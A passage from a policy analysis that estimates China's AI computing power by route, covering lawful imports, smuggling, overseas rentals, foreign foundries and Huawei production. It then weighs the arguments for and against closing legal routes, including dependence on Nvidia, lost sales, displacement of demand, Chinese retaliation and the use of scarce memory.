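| 90% H200s, 10% MI325Xs | 0.91 million | 1.29 million |
| All MI325Xs | 1.16 million | 1.58 million |

Even measured by total processing performance (TPP), these chips would have nearly tripled China's lawful imports. Companies requested 3.4 million chips, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. If most of those were H200s, their combined computing power would have exceeded ChinaTalk's April estimate of all the computing power China had.

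Judging by its revenue from licensed sales, Nvidia probably shipped 64,000 to 96,000 H200s in the quarter to October, or 7 to 11 percent of the approved chips. Including the previous quarter raises the upper estimate to about 140,000. Nvidia stopped shipping in November, and some of these chips may still be in storage in Hong Kong. Lawful purchases therefore probably total about 550,000 H100-equivalents.

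### Smuggled chips

The main estimates of smuggling cover different periods:

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, June 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
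| Institute for Progress, October 2026 | 2026 | about 1 million H100-equivalents | none reported |

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) drew on press reports and online listings from Chinese sellers. Server listings offered an average of about 1,200 controlled chips each, and the listings together implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS called these data "patchy and likely unreliable". Sellers can exaggerate, and two can advertise the same chips. The estimate covers only 2024, before Blackwell chips reached the market in quantity, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

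ChinaTalk took CNAS's figure for 2024, counted each chip as one H100, and added its own estimate of 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025. Its estimate for 2025 was 240,000 before prosecutors announced the Super Micro case.

Epoch AI looked at both ends of the trade. On the export side, it added up public allegations about diverted or missing chips, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Allegations involving Super Micro and Megaspeed account for almost 90 percent of that. The Megaspeed figure is based on the company's imports of at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so could be in China or in a data centre that Nvidia didn't visit, so Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were smuggled.

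Epoch AI then scaled up the alleged diversion to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that investigators and journalists have found about 25 percent of the trade, a rate influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. This assumption affects the estimate more than any of the cases does. If allegations covering 150,000 H100-equivalents are true, the total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 1.5 million at a rate of 10 percent. Epoch AI considers both rates plausible.

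On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each sold, as CNAS had done. It assumed that 82 percent of smuggled chips passed through dealers whom reporters could find. This gave a median of 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the allegations. Epoch AI combined the two into its estimate of 660,000. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both built on CNAS's work, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent estimates would be.

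Cases since April suggest that the list of allegations was incomplete. The Earthmade case, which became public in October, is not on it. At the price of the company's 27-server order, the alleged $300 million of hardware would be about 8,500 H100s, equal to nearly a third of the combined total, in H100-equivalents, for all the listed cases except Super Micro and Megaspeed.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that smuggling supplies about 22 percent of China's AI computing power in 2026, according to Mint. That is about 1 million of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents in IFP's total. Epoch AI estimated roughly a third, but it left rented chips out of China's total. Leaving them out would raise IFP's estimate to 29 percent.

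### Why the figures for renting differ

ChinaTalk's April estimate of rented computing power was 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk assigned a range to each known project, the largest being a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia. It added ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres based on tenders and press reports, then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals. The multiplier and the size of the Johor cluster are large sources of error.

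The later estimates give much smaller shares but similar amounts:

| Estimate | Rented | Total | Share rented |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.03 million | 2.8 million | 36% |
| IFP, October 2026 | about 1.1 million | 4.6 million | 24% |
| ChinaTalk, 24 November 2026 | about 1.2 million | about 6 million | about 20% |

In mid-November, ChinaTalk still put the rented share at two-fifths, apparently by rounding up its April result. A week later, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model and lowered the share to a fifth. The share fell because the estimated total more than doubled, to 6 million (a figure implied by the paper's other numbers), while the rented amount grew only slightly.

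ChinaTalk also says that rented chips make up a third of the computing power China can use to train its most advanced models. This share is higher than ChinaTalk's other current figure, a fifth, because the total includes only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, which excludes many of the chips inside China.

IFP counts computing power from Chinese-made chips, lawful imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. IFP forecast that rentals would reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, and SemiAnalysis expected Chinese internet companies' overseas leasing to double by 2029. Both forecasts came before the November rule on remote access, so neither is a good guide to how much computing power Chinese companies will now have.

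Estimates of current capacity can also include capacity that is only planned. ChinaTalk reported in November that sites in Johor and nearby Batam, Indonesia, with probable Chinese tenants added about 0.7 million H100-equivalents between January and October. That would mean only about 0.5 million of the 1.2 million it now estimates were in place at the start of the year, though it had counted 1.03 million in April. The April figure probably included clusters that were still being filled, or rentals in other places that the newer count misses. Some plans never materialise. Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, and BIS returned applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Southeast Asia.

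Rentals from large American cloud companies are the biggest unknown. ChinaTalk asked the four largest what share of their computing power served Chinese companies, and none would say. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) argues that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be adding more than 60 percent to China's AI computing power. Three sites in Johor hold about 94 percent of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants, but a count of large data centres would miss a Chinese company renting a few hundred chips from each of many providers.

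A second ChinaTalk article, by Nick Corvino, estimated how many chips China would need for the AI work it does, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. He assumed that 20 percent of China's installed chips were working at any moment, within a plausible range of 10 to 30 percent. At 10 percent, the same work would require 5.6 million H100-equivalents, and at 30 percent, 1.9 million. Because the estimate varies so much with this assumption, its match with the April count is weak confirmation.

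### Foreign foundries and Chinese production

ChinaTalk put the stock of Chinese-designed AI chips at 904,000 H100-equivalents in April, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C accounted for 701,000 of these, and Alibaba's chip division came second with about 70,000. The numbers come from company reports and Epoch AI's data, so the chip counts are more reliable than those for smuggled chips. The conversion to H100-equivalents is less reliable than the counts because it assumes the chips reach their advertised speeds.

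ChinaTalk counts these chips as domestic, but Huawei built some of them with dies that TSMC had made for Sophgo. The 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count needed 1.9 million dies, and TSMC had supplied nearly 3 million. TSMC could in principle have made every die in those chips, but Chinese factories also made some, so the foreign foundry route supplied at most 0.7 million H100-equivalents of the count. If Huawei used all 3 million dies in 910Cs without losing any, they would equal about 1.15 million H100s.

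Chinese production is growing quickly from this base. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. They would equal about 0.87 million H100s, counting each 910C as 0.77 H100s, which is ChinaTalk's rate, and each newer 950 chip as about half an H100, based on the speed Huawei announced. ServerNews reports that Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 percent of the computing power Nvidia ships worldwide.

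The Institute for Progress (IFP) gives a lower estimate. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites IFP figures of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents for Huawei in 2026 and 6.89 million for the United States. Even at 3.4 H100s per B300, the top of Huawei's range is only 0.54 million H100-equivalents. IFP was estimating advanced capacity, so it may have given little weight to the 950PR, which has slower memory. Huawei may narrow the gap in quality sooner than IFP expected. IFP had said that Huawei would not match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027, but Huawei has since brought its Ascend 960DT forward to the first quarter, according to ServerNews.

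Market shares can make China look much closer to self-sufficiency than it is, because they cover one year's sales inside China and so exclude rented chips and older stock, and probably most smuggling. TrendForce (2026) expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 90 percent of the country's high-end AI chip market this year. But Chinese technology executives surveyed in June said that only 30 percent of their spending on AI chips went to local products, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing's tech push*. IFP expects American-designed chips to provide about 65 percent of China's AI computing power in 2027.

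### What customs records and company accounts miss

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, or about 170,000 H100-equivalents at the prices it assumes for Super Micro's servers.

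The gap could have innocent causes too. Customs categories for servers include machines without AI chips. If a Malaysian server reaches China through Hong Kong, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong while China records an import from Malaysia. But a smuggler can also keep servers out of both countries' server figures by declaring them as something else.

Searches of individual shipments find much less. C4ADS found $13.4 million of restricted chips in trade records, and one Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of chips on one day in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Because one day can account for so much of the total, a few missing records could change it substantially.

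Nvidia's revenue by country, including its sales in Singapore, shows only where its customers are. Neither customs records nor revenue can measure how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, because a chip in Johor counts as a Malaysian import even if ByteDance is its only user.

### The routes compared

The table gives the best current estimate for each route in H100-equivalents. Domestic production already includes the foreign foundry figure, so adding both would count those chips twice. The other routes add up to about 4.4 million, which is close to IFP's total, although the smuggling figure for 2026 comes from IFP itself.

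| Route | Best current estimate | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful purchase | about 0.55 million since 2020 | good for earlier chips, fair for the H200, whose numbers depend on assumed prices |
| Rental | 1.0 to 1.2 million in late 2026 | fair for large sites in Southeast Asia, poor for American and European clouds |
| Smuggling | 0.66 million by the end of 2025 (range 0.29 to 1.6 million), perhaps 1 million in 2026 | poor, because the detection rate is a guess |
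| Foreign foundry | at most 0.7 million by early 2026 | poor, because the split between TSMC and Chinese dies is unknown |
| Domestic production | about 0.9 million by early 2026, and up to 0.9 million more from Huawei during the year | fair for chip numbers, weaker for real performance |

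## The arguments for and against closing the legal routes

Chinese companies legally buy or rent much of their AI computing power, and Chinese factories legally buy most of their foreign equipment. Congress or BIS could ban much of this trade. Opponents say that sales keep China dependent on American technology, and that bans will give the market to competitors, shift demand to other routes and lead China to retaliate.

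### Keeping China dependent on Nvidia

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, defended chip sales to China in written remarks to Congress on 1 December 2026. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), he accepted some national security limits but said a total ban would push China to build up its own industry. Some US officials agree. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

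Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, the company's software platform. Huang's side argues that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips will keep using CUDA, which will slow the growth of Chinese chipmakers and give the United States more influence over an industry that relies on American products.

The point about software is well founded. The House Select Committee on the CCP says most Chinese companies remain tied to CUDA, while the domestic alternatives come from a dozen chipmakers with incompatible software. A developer who adapts a program to Huawei's chips may have to adapt it again for Cambricon's. But Chinese developers also use CUDA on the 1.5 million H20s they already own and on smuggled and rented chips, so even without new sales, many would keep using it for years.

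It is less clear that selling American chips to China slows Chinese chipmakers. A memory shortage has limited Huawei's output, and if Huawei can sell every chip it makes, it doesn't lose a sale when Alibaba buys an Nvidia H200. Imports could still hurt Huawei by lowering prices and giving developers less reason to learn its software.

The Chinese government has promoted domestic chips whether or not Washington allowed sales. It adopted the "Made in China 2025" plan in 2015, seven years before the chip controls. After BIS began licensing the H200, Nvidia told investors that Beijing was restricting purchases. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, cite reports that Beijing sometimes also made companies buy domestic chips, under a "70:30" ratio. They expect H200 imports to serve as "a temporary bridge" while Chinese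 production grows. China also banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, according to NDTV's *Under Cover Of Trade Truce With Trump, China Expands Economic Pressure Toolkit*. Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association has said catching up will lead to "running alongside or even taking the lead".

Huang is probably right that unrestricted sales would hurt Chinese chipmakers, because Beijing would have little reason to ration H200s if Chinese companies preferred Huawei's chips. But American licences cannot bring about unrestricted sales while Beijing controls imports.

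Even if China became dependent, the United States would gain leverage only if it could credibly threaten to cut off supply, and each threat gives Chinese companies a reason to switch suppliers. Tang and Tran similarly argue that more monitoring under licence conditions makes sales safer for the United States but less attractive to China. In November 2026 President Trump suggested that Nvidia might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Chinese buyers would have to weigh that offer against their experience with the H20, which Washington cut off overnight in April 2025.

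Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, took the opposite view in January 2026, writing that not selling chips was the right strategy because sales would boost Chinese industry. Both men have a commercial interest in the question, since Nvidia profits from the sales and Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers.

Huang and Amodei could both be right, because the same H200 may take a sale from Huawei and help DeepSeek train a better model. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the People's Daily in 2025 that there was no need to worry about chips, because combining many weaker ones could match the best results. Anyone who cares most about AI models in the next few years has reason to side with Amodei, while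 Huang's case is stronger for someone more worried about Chinese chipmakers in the 2030s.

### Losing sales to competitors

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, argued in 2023 that broad, unilateral restrictions would weaken those companies. ASML and other toolmakers have similarly argued that they will lose sales to foreign or Chinese suppliers and have less revenue to spend on research.

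In Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025), a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson agreed, saying, "Tripping others won't make you run faster," and warning that American industry would become less competitive.

American companies lose sales to companies in allied countries when the United States restricts exports alone. In 2024, Japan's Tokyo Electron sold more equipment to restricted Chinese companies than the three big American toolmakers combined. But this is a better argument for making allies adopt the same rules, as the MATCH Act would, than for letting everyone sell.

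Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market also grew, from 6 percent in 2020 to just over a quarter by 2026. Controls probably contributed, because a factory that fears losing its foreign supplier has a reason to try a Chinese machine. But Chinese factories' purchases of foreign equipment also rose sharply between 2022 and 2024, and state support and the building boom would have helped Chinese toolmakers even without controls. Partial controls may be the worst choice for Washington, since they encourage factories to test Chinese machines while letting them keep producing with foreign ones.

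Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography is the best test of an early, country-wide ban. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China, and the House committee says China still cannot make 5-nanometre chips at scale. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen, which produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Even if the team succeeds by then, the ban will have delayed China by about a decade.

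China is also developing its own deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, even though it has been able to buy many from ASML, so continued sales don't stop it from seeking a replacement either. But EUV machines are unusually well suited to a ban because ASML is the only supplier. A similar ban on cleaning or etching machines would probably delay China less, since Chinese companies already make them.

The loss of revenue is a more serious problem for toolmakers than for Nvidia:

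| Sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|
| Three American toolmakers to all of China, fiscal 2025: about $19 billion | about 32% |
| The same toolmakers to already restricted Chinese companies, 2024: $786 million | under 2% |
| Nvidia's licensed data-centre sales to China, quarter to October 2026: $2.4 billion | about 2% of data-centre revenue |

A ban on all equipment sales to China could force toolmakers to cut research, but a ban limited to already restricted companies would barely affect American toolmakers. Huang has put China's AI market at $50 billion a year. Even if Nvidia won all of it, the revenue would equal only about 12 percent of its data-centre sales at their current rate of roughly $430 billion a year. When chips are scarce, Nvidia can also use much of the same manufacturing capacity to supply other customers.

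Foreign data centres might also turn to Chinese chips to avoid American checks on their customers. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, a Carnegie Endowment article, discusses this risk but notes that Chinese suppliers have very few chips to export. For now, a Malaysian operator that gave up Nvidia would have trouble getting enough chips to fill its data centre. The risk will grow if Huawei increases its output.

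### Moving demand to other routes

If BIS closes one route, Chinese companies will look for another. Under the strong version of this displacement argument, they will obtain just as much computing power, so closing the route achieves nothing. Under the weak version, some demand moves to other routes, but the companies pay more, wait longer or get less computing power.

Chris McGuire, the former US official, accepts the weak form of this argument. He told ChinaTalk that smugglers would move from Malaysia "to Bhutan or Nepal or somewhere else", and he predicts renters will move to Virginia. He still supports the November 2026 rule because he thinks it will significantly reduce China's access.

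The strong form of this argument holds only if another route has enough spare capacity at a similar price. No such route existed for EUV machines, and smuggling could not easily replace rentals. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress had forecast that rented chips would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 and smuggled chips 7 percent, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). To replace all the rentals, smuggling would have to be more than five times the forecast level.

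Moving a lease to another country doesn't help a large tenant either. Tan reports that Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. Japan is not one of the five countries with new licence requirements, but those chips have about 45 times the computing power that the new rule lets a data centre rent to Chinese companies without a licence.

American data centres are the main exception, because they have ample capacity and the rule doesn't cover them. Tan thinks Chinese companies have preferred other countries because American authorities can collect intelligence more easily in the United States.

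Opening a legal route can also displace another. Tang and Tran point out that Chinese companies might rent less computing power if they could buy more H200s, so a licensed sale doesn't necessarily add its full computing power to China's total. The strong form of the displacement argument is also hard to reconcile with Huang's argument, because if Chinese companies can always get the same number of Nvidia chips, closing a legal route gives them no new reason to buy from Huawei.

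Better evidence could distinguish the two forms:

| Measure | Strong form predicts | Weak form predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the same server in China and abroad | little change in the gap | a wider gap |
| China's computing power from all routes | growth as before | slower growth |
| Chinese rentals in the United States | full replacement of lost foreign rentals | partial replacement |
| Largest Chinese training runs | the same size and timing | smaller or later runs |

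Prices are the easiest to observe. The price of an H200 server in mainland China roughly tripled in the year to late October 2026. But that increase came before the rule, and worldwide memory shortages and Beijing's import limits also raised prices. To isolate the effect of American controls, researchers would need to compare prices for the same server in China and abroad, before and after the rule.

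Investors seemed to expect some effect. On 17 November, shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by more than 6 percent, while shares in SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, rose by as much as 9 percent. South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers also suspended some shipments to Chinese customers, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*. Both are early signs, and suspended shipments may resume once suppliers have licences.

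BIS is trying to discourage displacement by pressuring other governments. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) says countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower export control status. Singapore said it was studying the rule and discussing it with American officials, according to India TV's *China calls new US semiconductor restrictions 'economic coercion' ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*. The Dutch government has been less cautious and openly opposes new equipment rules.

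### Chinese retaliation

China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which chipmakers use, and about 93 percent of the world's magnets. Some opponents of tighter controls argue that Beijing will retaliate by withholding such goods, and that this will harm the United States more than the controls help it. They argue that China will keep supplying these goods if the United States holds back.

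Beijing has encouraged the first belief. After the November 2026 rule, Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* quoted the commerce ministry as saying: "Should the US side insist on going its own way, China will take countermeasures". The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026). But China's responses have varied:

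| American action | Chinese response |
|---|---|
| December 2024: new controls on chips and equipment | ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025: tariffs, eventually 145 percent | controls on seven rare earths, and a halt to magnet sales |
| September 2025: Affiliates Rule | much wider rare-earth controls ten days later |
| November 2026: rule on remote access | threat of countermeasures, then an extended pause of the 2024 mineral ban |

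The best evidence for the retaliation argument comes from the autumn of 2025. Wu Xinbo, an adviser to the Chinese foreign ministry, called the Affiliates Rule "extremely malicious" (Liu, 2025, *China says it didn’t reignite trade tensions with the US, Trump did*). China responded with export controls on 12 of the 17 rare earths and on some foreign products containing them. It would review rare earth exports for use in advanced chips case by case (Liu, 2025, *Xi reignites tensions ahead of Trump meeting with dramatic curbs*).

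China's new controls were so detailed that they probably took more than ten days to write, so the Affiliates Rule may have determined their timing more than their content. China also had other complaints, including planned American port fees on Chinese-built ships. Still, Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for China pausing the controls. This showed Beijing that retaliation could work, so Washington also has a reason not to give in every time.

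The threat of Chinese retaliation is serious, since China's rare-earth restrictions in early 2025 caused shortages at American carmakers within weeks. But those restrictions were a response to tariffs, so they don't show how readily China would retaliate over chip controls.

After the November 2026 rule, Beijing held back from retaliating. On 24 November it extended the pause in its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January 2027. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* that China was being patient while Washington decided what to do. "We do have many options," he added. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing kept "a re-escalation switch" in case the next American restriction went further.

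Several things could explain this patience. Xi and Trump had just met in Shenzhen, and Xi wants stable relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that Nvidia had reinstated Huang the day before, after Trump lobbied for him. Existing data centres with Chinese tenants have until 17 February to obtain licences, so Beijing has not yet seen how strictly BIS will enforce the rule.

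The United States has gotten only some of what it wanted by holding back new restrictions. The Business Times describes a tacit bargain in which the United States would avoid new technology restrictions and China would supply minerals. But American officials were complaining about slow magnet shipments even before the November rule. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund says in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China's general licensing requirements and its ban on exports for the American military remained in effect. China also used the truce to prepare new ways of retaliating, an approach that Joe Mazur, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, summed up as "if you want peace, prepare for war". These include rules that let China seize the assets of foreign companies it accuses of discriminating against its supply chains.

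January 2027 may provide a clearer test, because the tariff truce, the pause in rare-earth controls and the suspension of the Affiliates Rule all end on the 10th. But on 25 November Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including 20 percent on Chinese goods, so any retaliation could have more than one cause. Retaliation might also be harder to settle if Congress passes the new export controls, because Trump could not suspend a law the way he had BIS suspend its own rule to end the 2025 dispute.

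### Scarce memory and military-linked buyers

Supporters of tighter controls also argue that sales to China use up scarce memory and packaging that American and allied companies need. The House committee cites reports that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were asking Micron for as much memory as it could supply, whatever the price.

The H200 and the newer B200 use the same generation of memory, so their memory capacities give a rough idea of the cost:

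| H200s for China | B200s with the same total memory |
|---|---|
| 64,000 to 140,000, the likely shipments by October 2026 | 47,000 to 103,000 |
| 880,000, if all the chips BIS had approved by May were H200s | about 650,000 |

Those 650,000 B200s would have about two thirds more processing power than the H200s they replaced. This comparison assumes that Nvidia could get enough packaging and other parts, and it applies only to new production. Selling China an existing H200 takes nothing from American customers if they want newer chips, and Tang and Tran say American data centres were already retiring H200s. The argument is strongest if Nvidia makes more H200s for China while its other customers are waiting. Any unused H200s in Hong Kong would be a particularly poor use of scarce memory.

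Supporters of closing the legal routes also object that nearly a third of the chips BIS approved were for four companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. One of them, Tencent, called its own listing "clearly a mistake" in January 2025. Being listed does not prove that a company will use particular chips for military work, but American officials would struggle to find out if it did.

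Refusing these sales would do little to stop a military laboratory that needs only a few dozen chips, since universities with defence ties have bought that many restricted chips without licences. Refusal would matter more if the Chinese armed forces came to rely on models that Tencent or Alibaba had trained on tens of thousands of chips, because it is much harder to obtain that many unnoticed.
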